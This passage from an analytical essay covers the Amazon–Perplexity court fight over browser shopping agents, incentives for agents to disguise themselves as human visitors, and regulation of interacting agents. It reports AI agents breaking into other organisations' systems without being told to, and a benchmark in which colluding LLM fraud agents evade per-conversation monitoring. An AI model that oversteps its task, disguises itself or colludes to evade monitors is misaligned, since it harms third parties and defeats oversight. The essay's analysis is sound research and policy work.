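Amazon also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. The judges found its evidence of harm abstract, and its expert could not fully reproduce the claimed security risks. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

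### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the case has returned to the trial court. They did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough if Amazon objects. They also did not decide whether Comet should have identified itself, because that no longer mattered once they found that Perplexity wasn't accessing the site.

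They also said that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website from its developer's servers. This gives developers a legal reason to run agents through the user's computer, where it is also hardest for websites to tell an agent from a customer. Such an agent could still identify itself, but the ruling gives developers no incentive to make it do so.

Contract law is Amazon's most obvious alternative. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Pattison and colleagues describe an earlier dispute, between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, in which the courts allowed scraping of public pages but upheld a site's right to ban bots in its terms. Amazon could also claim trespass, but that would be harder. In 2000 a court stopped a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but in 2003 California's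 highest court rejected Intel's claim over mass emails that had not harmed its servers. An agent that visits one customer's account adds little traffic, so Amazon would probably have to prove harm from many agents together.

Makers of agents could still lose such cases. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls that Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds in 2007 against the maker of software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets.

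The ruling may also expose users, because if the customer accesses the site, the customer also breaks its terms. HaystackID cites a warning by the writer Mike Masnick that platforms could pursue users, as the recording industry once sued its own customers. It would be simpler for platforms to close users' accounts, and probably more common. GigU's drivers in Brazil face the same problem, since the app's victory in court did not protect their accounts. A customer who wanted to dispute a closure might need records of what the agent did, and Perplexity may hold some of them.

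Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* had predicted that such disputes would move to contract law, and they soon did. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions customers had agreed to, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

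The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended closely on facts about how the Assistant works, so Amazon could reopen the main question by proving those facts wrong. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

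### Security, advertising and choice

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. In its October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*, Perplexity says that login details stay on the user's device. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon can't easily check either claim from outside, and it has some reason to worry about software that could mistake text on a web page for its user's instructions.

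Agents can also distort advertising. If an agent opens sponsored listings while comparing products, advertisers may pay for views and clicks even though no person saw the ads. A shop that can't recognise agents can't exclude their views and clicks from what it charges advertisers. This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but not to block those that do.

Amazon's complaints about the customer's experience are weaker. It says that Comet doesn't offer to add products to an existing delivery, and that agents bypass the recommendations Amazon bases on a customer's history. A customer who misses these features can stop using the agent. Some customers may want an agent because it ignores recommendations.

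Perplexity says that Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to get customers to spend more. Lin and colleagues predicted that large platforms would have this motive. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so customers who want one may have to accept an agent that also serves Amazon. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

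Amazon also claims the right to choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that both should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that lists other firms' products and takes a commission, but it fits Comet less well because Comet's users order from their own accounts, much as they would by hand. Still, Amazon is right that delivery apps don't usually pose as ordinary customers.

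### Why an agent may keep quiet

Agent identification lets an agent show that it is an agent and whom it acts for. An honest agent may gain nothing by identifying itself. Perplexity knew that Amazon would use an identifying name to block the Assistant, so giving the name would have ended the service.

Chen and colleagues measured refusal rates of 21% for ChatGPT-User and 0.5% for Firefox. Suppose these rates apply elsewhere, and an agent has to visit ten sites to compare prices, each of which decides independently. An agent that identifies itself would get into all ten only 9% of the time (0.79 to the tenth power), while one disguised as Firefox would do so 95% of the time.

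Proof of identity would help an honest agent, but its user would still do better with a disguised one. If proof reduced refusals by 77% for every agent, as it did for Anthropic's fetcher in the same experiment, the chance of a refusal at each site would fall from 21% to about 5%, and the honest agent would get into all ten sites 61% of the time.

Few agents offer such proof. According to one vendor, 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified identity. Vendors in this field may profit from making the problem look large, and they have to guess from behaviour whether a session without a verified identity is legitimate. Still, the figure is consistent with the incentives.

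Because few agents identify themselves, websites also find it harder to reward those that do. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 sessions from legitimate agents and 500 from malicious ones. If 97.7% of the legitimate agents lack proof of identity, a shop that refuses every agent without it turns away 977 legitimate customers' agents to stop the 500. If only 10% lacked proof, it would turn away 100. Each agent that identifies itself therefore makes the unidentified ones slightly more suspect, but the first developers to identify their agents carry the burden while others get most of the benefit.

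Websites can still block agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon recognised and blocked it. Agents from small developers may escape notice for longer than those from a company as prominent as Meta.

### Standards for identity and payment

The simplest form of identification is a published name and a list of the network addresses the agent's requests come from. Only 7 of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues studied offered this. This method suits agents that run on their makers' servers, but not an agent like Comet's, whose requests come from the user's address.

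Pattison and colleagues think developers could build something better from existing standards. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a person give a program limited permission to use an account without revealing the password. A shop could use it to let an agent search and fill a basket but not change the delivery address. A related standard, OpenID Connect, confirms who the user is. Verifiable Credentials are signed digital statements that a website can check, and Decentralized Identifiers are names that their holders can prove they control without a central registry.

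Many websites already use OAuth and OpenID Connect for ordinary logins. Using them to show that a particular customer has authorised a particular agent is still mostly a proposal. It also requires the website's cooperation, so a shop that wants no agents can decline to issue permissions. Cloudflare has proposed its own way to recognise properly identified agents. The proposal carries some weight because many websites already use Cloudflare to decide which visitors to admit.

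The widest agreement on shopping and payment described so far is the common protocol that Google developed with Shopify and several large retailers, not including Amazon. Publishers can use Cloudflare to charge automated visitors for each page they request, or license their work through marketplaces such as TollBit, RedPine and RSL. Some publishers license their work directly. For example, Pattison and colleagues cite News Corp's deal with Meta, which is worth up to $50 million a year to News Corp.

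The payment per visit could be small. If a page earns $5 in advertising per thousand human views, half a cent would replace the revenue from one view. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Twenty pages at half a cent each would cost 10 cents, which many users would pay for a good answer. People rarely want to decide whether one article is worth half a cent, but an agent could decide for them. A shop such as Amazon loses the chance to influence what the customer buys, which is harder to price.

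### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. Delegation means that a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, because blocking that person also blocks the patient's own authority. The agent may do only what the user could do and has asked for, so it would not be allowed to also collect training data for its maker.

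One objection is that services can stop people from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an agent was never going to be a customer. This reply works for a newspaper subscription, but it leaves out the agent's maker. Amazon objects mostly to the maker, which may gain data, fees or a new relationship with the shop's customers.

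Agents should disclose that they are agents and who authorised them. Where people can browse anonymously, an agent would only have to prove that somebody had authorised it, without saying who. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, because otherwise a user whose agent returns poor results can't tell whether the agent is bad or the site has secretly hindered it.

Under proportional restriction, a platform could limit agents only to prevent a concrete risk, supported by evidence from incidents or safety tests. The limit would have to help prevent that risk, be the mildest measure that is enough, and have drawbacks no greater than its benefits. Server load, fraud, privacy and safety would count as good reasons, as would protecting a forum meant for people, such as a support group. Keeping customers locked in or protecting the platform's own agent from rivals would not.

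These tests would probably allow Amazon to demand that agents identify themselves and handle passwords safely. They would make a complete ban hard to justify if an agent met those demands. Lost advertising revenue is the most contentious reason for a ban. Pattison and colleagues suggest that it may not justify one, because people are also allowed to use ad blockers. But the law that allows ad blockers doesn't require publishers to serve people who use them, and many publishers have asked those readers to leave or pay. So the comparison supports a right to use agents better than it supports a duty for websites to admit them.

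### Rules that might support them

Pattison and colleagues doubt that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could create a general right of access, because appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. The agency could still act against deception. If a company sells a subscription as full access but quietly blocks or slows its customers' agents, it may be misleading them about something that affects what they buy.

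Competition law offers outside agents less help, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Courts have made exceptions for redesigns that only exclude rivals, as when the medical company C.R. Bard changed its biopsy gun so that other makers' needles wouldn't fit. A similar exception might cover a website that changed its pages only to confuse outside agents, but probably not one that could point to a real security benefit.

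Legislation could go further. Pattison and colleagues think the most plausible starting point is to require disclosure and common identification standards. They would also limit blanket bans that push people towards a platform's own agent. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that is close to their proposals. Boulos, one of the paper's authors, works for a company that would benefit from such rules, but the proposals also give websites more protection than an unlimited right of access would.

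### Scrapers, volunteers and contracts

Companies that gather training data might disguise their scrapers as users' agents. In 2025, training scrapers generated up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents, according to data from sites that use Cloudflare. Pattison and colleagues respond that websites could still block anything without proper identification. This would stop crude impostors, but someone would also have to audit the AI companies, because identification wouldn't reveal what a company does with a page after a real user's agent has read it.

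Agents could also overwhelm sites that depend on human effort. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers spotted it, and it identified itself as an AI before they banned it. The people who check articles can handle one such agent, but hundreds could exhaust them. The proposed principles would allow Wikipedia's ban because the harm is clear. They would be harder to apply to a slow increase in the number of agents if no single agent does noticeable damage.

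Rinehart thinks the strongest objection to a right of access is that it would override private contracts. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, and Amazon never agreed to deal with Perplexity. This objection has mattered more since August 2026, because contract law is now the main obstacle for agents that run in a user's browser. Pattison and colleagues openly want to change the law on this point. They argue that platforms that present themselves as open marketplaces shouldn't also dictate how people use them, and point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

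Governments already override many terms in consumer contracts, so the objection can't be decisive by itself. It is more persuasive for small websites, whose owners would have to prove that every restriction was necessary and might not be able to afford a dispute. A right of access could therefore be limited to the largest platforms, where customers have fewer alternatives and can't negotiate the terms. Smaller sites would still have to disclose what they block.

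### Making honest identification pay

A user is better off with an honest agent if the expected loss from being caught using a disguised one exceeds the value of the extra access. Let s be the chance that a disguised agent completes its task, h the chance that an honest one does, V the value of the task, p the chance of being caught and L the resulting loss. Honesty is better when pL > (s − h)V. The table applies this to the ten-site task again, with V set at $5 and L, the loss of an account, at $100.

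| Treatment of honest agents | Honest agent completes the task | Honesty pays if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sites refuse 21% without proof | 9% | 4.3% |
| Proof cuts refusals to about 5% | 61% | 1.7% |
| Rules cut refusals to 1% | 90% | 0.2% |

A website can therefore make disguise harder or let in more of the agents that identify themselves. The second approach seems better while agents in users' browsers are so hard to detect. Stricter detection would also catch more people whose behaviour looks automated. If almost every website admitted honest agents, even occasional detection would be enough to deter disguise.

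The penalty also has to fall on the developer, who decides whether the agent identifies itself. When a shop closes an account, it punishes the customer, who may not know what the developer chose, and the developer keeps the subscription fee. Fines or damages for developers who disguise their agents would be fairer. Under the August ruling, the CFAA doesn't provide these penalties for agents like Comet's, so they would have to come from contracts or new legislation.

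Lawmakers would have to introduce a duty to identify agents together with some limit on blocking them, because neither would do much good alone. If the law only required identification, Amazon could easily exclude every agent that identified itself, and users who wanted an agent would have to choose between Amazon's own and one from a dishonest developer. With only a right of access, shops couldn't separate customers' agents from thieves' bots or charge for heavy use.

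Some shops may not need a law. A retailer that wants to win customers from Amazon has good reason to admit identified agents, and the companies that joined Google's protocol are already moving towards doing so. If they gain enough sales from it, developers will have a reason to identify their agents at those shops, even if they disguise them elsewhere. Amazon has less to gain from admitting identified agents, because most of its customers will probably still visit the site themselves if it turns their agents away.

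## Overseeing many agents that adapt to one another

A shop can't see what a customer told an agent to do, and the agent's developer can't see which requests the shop found suspicious. A regulator usually sees neither until somebody complains. But unlike the parties, it may be able to compare records from both sides and make rules that bind both.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is hard because many companies share responsibility for what an agent does, and regulators have little capacity to follow agents' actions. The paper criticises the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by their intended use, and models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Neither shows how an agent will behave when it meets other agents.

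### Why checking each agent can miss the problem

American regulators concluded that a single selling program triggered the flash crash of 6 May 2010. It was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Even so, *Crash Cart*, a statement by a member of the commission that regulates futures, found "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

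Trading volume is a bad guide to demand when other programs are passing the same contracts back and forth, so the rule that the program sells quickly only when the market is busy is less cautious than it looks. In one 14-second period, high-speed trading programs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

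To illustrate the loop, suppose the selling program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, high-speed programs resell each of those contracts k times, and other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute. If volume was V in the last minute, it will be 10,000 + 0.09(1 + k)V in the next.

| Times each contract is resold (k) | Volume per minute settles at | Selling program's sales per minute |
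|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 |
| 12 | Never settles | Keep rising |

Someone who tested the selling program alone would see only the top row. Above about ten resales, sales grow without limit, even though nobody has changed any program. The high-speed programs could also pass their own tests, since each holds few contracts at any moment.

CME, which runs the exchange, defended the seller, saying the orders were legitimate and made up 1.3% of the day's volume (reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Legitimate orders that make up a small share of volume can still feed a loop. An automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The regulators concluded that a pause gives people time to reconsider and programs time to reset (also reproduced on Misunderstood Finance).

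Tests of single agents can also miss slower feedback loops. In the "bot wars" over prior authorisation, for instance, every question and answer may be reasonable while the number of messages keeps growing. Hammond and colleagues therefore want developers to test their agents together. They expect commercial secrecy to hinder this and suggest that governments could help organise the tests.

Agents can also fail together without interacting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models may converge on the same strategy or mistake. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model and make the same errors, the chance is 5%. An inspector who checked the lenders one at a time would find the same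 error rate in both cases.

### An experiment with colluding fraud agents

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAFF-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how much more harm fraudulent agents do by working together. It simulates a social network where 10 malicious agents try to get money from 100 honest ones, all run by language models. The 28 kinds of fraud include fake investments and bogus charities. The malicious agents post in public, build trust in private messages and then ask for a transfer. They share a goal but decide for themselves whether and how to cooperate.

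With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the malicious agents defrauded 41% of the honest ones. That fell to 17% when the researchers stopped them from coordinating in private. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more persuasive in private conversations, succeeding in 64% of them compared with 60% for DeepSeek-R1, but it defrauded only 17% of the honest agents.

DeepSeek-R1 did more damage because its agents promoted the fraud in public. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents, which kept their posts in other users' feeds. They also worked on the same targets. Of the agents they targeted, 41% dealt with at least two fraudsters, compared with 6% for the weaker DeepSeek-V3. A monitor that checked each conversation separately would miss this pattern.

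Ren and colleagues then tested three defences. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster.

| Defence | Honest agents defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that removes suspects | 3% | 6.7% |
| All honest agents share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

The monitor, a language model, scored each account on its public posts and comments. It caught about three-quarters of the malicious agents and removed no honest ones. Sharing warnings worked almost as well when only half the honest agents took part, which is encouraging because many people never report fraud.

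Ren and colleagues take the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% as a sign that malicious agents adapt to warnings. This is weak evidence, since each run had only 10 to 15 victims. Without any defence, the same pair of models produced victim rates of 11%, 12% and 15% in different parts of the paper, so the apparent benefit of warnings could also be chance. The drops to 2% and 3% are less likely to be chance.

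The monitor's perfect record with honest agents also doesn't rule out many wrongful removals on a large network. A monitor that wrongly removed 3% of honest users would sometimes make no mistakes among 100 of them, but it would remove 30,000 out of a million. The researchers didn't report testing the monitor against DeepSeek-R1, the best colluder, and the malicious agents had no chance to practise against the monitor.

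Better agents also protected their users. When the honest agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead of a weaker model, the share defrauded fell from 11% to 1%. This supports the resource view and suggests that people with cheaper, weaker agents have the most to gain from a good monitor.

### A model in which both sides keep improving

In MAFF-Bench the models' abilities are fixed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both keep improving. They work at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but the views in the paper are their own. They distinguish detection, which has to keep pace with the attacker, from structural prevention, which removes the means of doing harm. For example, a bank could monitor the transfers an agent makes (detection) or not give it the ability to make transfers (structural prevention).

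Suppose the attacker's capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate g each year. If matching one unit of capability costs k a year, and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, detection costs k/(r − g) in total. Removing the dangerous power has a one-time fixed cost. The table uses Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures, with k = 0.5 and r = 10%.

| Attacker's yearly growth | Total cost of detection | Cost of removal |
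|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 3.75% | 8 | 2 |
| 9% | 50 | 2 |

A defender with a budget of 8 can't keep up with an attacker that grows faster than 3.75% a year.

Nagaraj and Lee also model partial prevention, such as hardening a system without removing any of its powers. The attacker's capability a changes at the rate a(μe^(−θP) − δ), where P is the amount of prevention. Capability grows when prevention is low and shrinks when prevention is high, because attackers gain less from improving when there is little left to attack. Prevention changes at the rate π − ξa, where π is the amount the defender adds per year and ξa is the amount the attacker removes by finding new ways to do harm.

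With these figures, capability shrinks if P is above 1.61, and prevention grows if a is below 0.6. The two sides could balance at exactly P = 1.61 and a = 0.6, but that balance is unstable. From almost any other start, the threat either fades away or grows without limit. The contest therefore has no lasting balance in which both sides stay active, and a defender who starts late may never catch up.

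Firms left to themselves also do too little to prevent attacks, because each counts the harm an attack would do to itself but not the harm that would spread from it to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, a compulsory minimum level of prevention, set higher for firms that could spread more harm, cut expected harm by 39%. Coordination among the firms wouldn't achieve this, because in the model each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

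Adding more monitors doesn't help much if they share a blind spot. If ten monitors make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error to 10% of a single monitor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 55%, and adding more monitors can't bring it below 50%.

The case for structural prevention depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It applies to harm that nobody can undo and that no reviewer can stop in time. The equation for that harm has no term for detection, so the conclusion that detection can't reduce it follows from how the model was set up. This part of the argument hardly applies to stolen card payments, because banks refund most of them. It applies better to cases where a patient goes without urgent treatment.

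Removal also costs little in the model because the model leaves out the value of the power removed. Suppose that stopping an agent from making transfers costs its owner 1 a year in lost convenience. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss adds 10 to the cost of removal, bringing it to 12. Detection then costs less than removal in the first two rows of the table, but still costs much more in the last.

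New methods of attack weaken the case further. Nagaraj and Lee show that the cost advantage of partial prevention grows without limit only if more capable attackers find no new ways to do harm (ξ = 0). In payments ξ is clearly above zero, since many criminals turned to deceiving customers as cards became harder to copy. The model's parameters are also all invented, and the growth rate of real attackers, which matters most, is unknown. The model gives a good reason to withhold powers that could do irreversible harm, but not to cut back on monitoring ordinary fraud.

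### Signs that a contest is doing harm

An overseer could use five measures to judge whether a contest is escalating harmfully.

| Measure | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | The monitor's owner | Owners rarely investigate the people they refuse |
| Total cost per decision | Each side has its own part | The cost per message can fall while messages multiply |
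| Appeals and their success rate | The monitor's owner, and makers of appeal software | Few appeals may mean that people have given up |
| Speed at which a detector loses accuracy | The monitor's owner | Retraining can hide the loss |
| Harm to people without agents | Usually nobody | Other causes can produce the same harm |

A detector's owner can measure how fast it loses accuracy by keeping a frozen copy and testing it on new confirmed cases. Suppose a copy frozen in January catches 90% of fraud at first and 81% three months later. If a copy frozen in July loses as much in one month, opponents are adapting three times as fast. The live detector might catch 90% throughout because its owner keeps retraining it, so an overseer who looked only at the live detector's catch rate would miss the change.

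The success rate of appeals is easy to misread unless an overseer also knows how many succeeded and what it cost to review the rest. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 appeals and grants 500, then a year later receives 5,000 and grants 1,000. Twice as many people have had a wrong decision reversed, but the success rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, and the insurer could say that software is flooding it with weak cases. The insurer also had to pay for reviewing the 4,000 appeals it rejected.

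Harm to people without agents is the hardest to measure because neither side has a reason to record it. An overseer could submit matched applications, some prepared with an agent and some without, and compare the outcomes. It could also survey people who gave up on applying.

A reasonable test for harmful escalation is whether total costs and harm to bystanders both rise for several quarters while decisions get no more accurate. No single measure is enough, because a new kind of attack can raise false alarms for a few weeks without starting a lasting trend. The overseer would need data from both sides to apply this test, and therefore the legal power to demand it.

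### What an overseer can do

The main tools differ in how much evidence supports them and in who bears the cost.

| Tool | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing monitors against adaptive opponents | In simulations, detectors trained against varied opponents missed far fewer new ones | Skilled testers, and the risk of leaking weaknesses |
| Rate limits, pauses and fees | Prices began to recover after the 2010 trading halt | Delay for honest heavy users, and fees that poorer people can't afford |
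| A right to human appeal | Insurers reverse most of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal | Staff time, which grows with the number of appeals |
| Incident reports | Little direct evidence that they reduce harm | Paperwork, and bad publicity for companies that look hardest |
| Liability of principals | Penalties deter in models where detection is credible | Lawsuits, and fewer useful agents |

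Financial regulators in Europe and Britain already use tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. Nagaraj and Lee argue that testers shouldn't rely on past incidents, because most criminals want money and avoid the most destructive attacks. They propose starting from a disaster and working back to what could cause it. That seems sensible for a payment system but excessive for a recruiter's CV filter, where testing the false-alarm rate would be more useful.

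A refundable fee can discourage hopeless submissions without blocking good ones. Suppose an appeal has a $10 fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, and success is worth $100. An appeal with a probability of success p is worth making if 100p exceeds 10(1 − p), so p must be above about 9%. People who don't have $10 couldn't appeal, so the fee would need a waiver, and agents would soon learn to request one.

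Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting how often agents update, or how much they change in one update. This could slow a feedback loop, but if a bank had to wait a month before retraining its fraud detector, thieves could keep using a new trick until then. Such limits are therefore better suited to contests between lawful parties.

Appealing to a human protects people only if the reviewer has time and is willing to disagree with the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among the main dangers oversight that is overloaded before people can intervene. If 1,000 appeals take half an hour each, reviewers need 500 hours. If appeals increase tenfold and reviewers still have only 500 hours, they can spend three minutes on each. Even people who can intervene may defer to a machine. Hammond and colleagues describe a case from 2003 in which the operators of an American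 missile defence system had a minute to override it but chose to trust it. The system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

Hammond and colleagues argue that private companies tend to provide too few tools for reporting incidents, which may justify government support. Laws already require some companies to report cyber incidents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that a failure in a shared model could spread across the financial system, so a useful incident report would name the model and the other agents involved. Regulators could then notice that twenty small incidents had one cause. They would also need power over the model's supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* expects Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

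### When nobody told the agent to do it

The tools above are mostly meant for cases where somebody chose to evade a monitor. An agent may also get round another party's controls because doing so helps with its task, without its principal asking it to. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to.

Criminal law may not reach such cases. Tucker (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the CFAA applies to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to its company. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the government could still act against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The FBI's director has suggested that the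 bureau would pursue people who build models to commit crimes, which would leave out most harm that agents cause without being instructed to.

Civil law isn't clear either. The head of Hugging Face, one of the affected companies, wanted a way to hold developers accountable but wasn't planning to sue, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

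One of the two gaps Hammond and colleagues identify is that a person is often liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user should have expected the harm, perhaps neither has to pay. The companies' own disclosures weaken that defence, because developers can no longer easily call such behaviour unforeseeable. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked.

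The other gap appears when several agents cause harm together. Courts could use joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any responsible party. That party can then seek shares from the others. This helps victims but could be harsh on a small company that contributed little and is the easiest to sue.

Agents that run in a user's browser raise a further problem. Suppose a customer asks one to get a refund, and it opens extra accounts to get around the shop's limit on requests. On the reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the customer, not the developer, has accessed the shop's system. But the customer never meant to break the limit, so there may be nobody who both accessed the system and intended the breach. The court hasn't decided such a case.

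For consumer agents, developers should probably bear most of the liability, because customers can't inspect or retrain the agent. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 100,000 tasks and causes $50,000 of damage each time, or 50 cents per task on average. A safeguard that costs 20 cents per task and halves the risk would prevent 25 cents of damage per task. The developer will add the safeguard if it has to pay for the damage, but otherwise it saves 20 cents per task by leaving it out. A business that gives its own agent broad powers should bear more of the liability, because it could have withheld those powers.

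The main objection is that developers might respond by building agents that give up at every obstacle, including a broken form that the user is entitled to get past. A narrower duty, requiring agents to stop and ask when a site explicitly refuses them, would reduce this problem. Developers would also have to keep records of each agent's instructions and actions. Without those records, a court couldn't tell whether an agent overstepped on its own or because a customer told it to. The records would contain a lot of private information, so the law would have to limit who could see them and for how long.

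The other party's software has to respond to an agent's actions before any court does, and it can't determine whether the customer instructed the agent to take them. If a shop bans everyone who uses the same agent product, thousands of customers lose access because of what one customer's agent did. If the shop could identify the individual agent and reach an emergency contact at its developer, it could have only that agent stopped.
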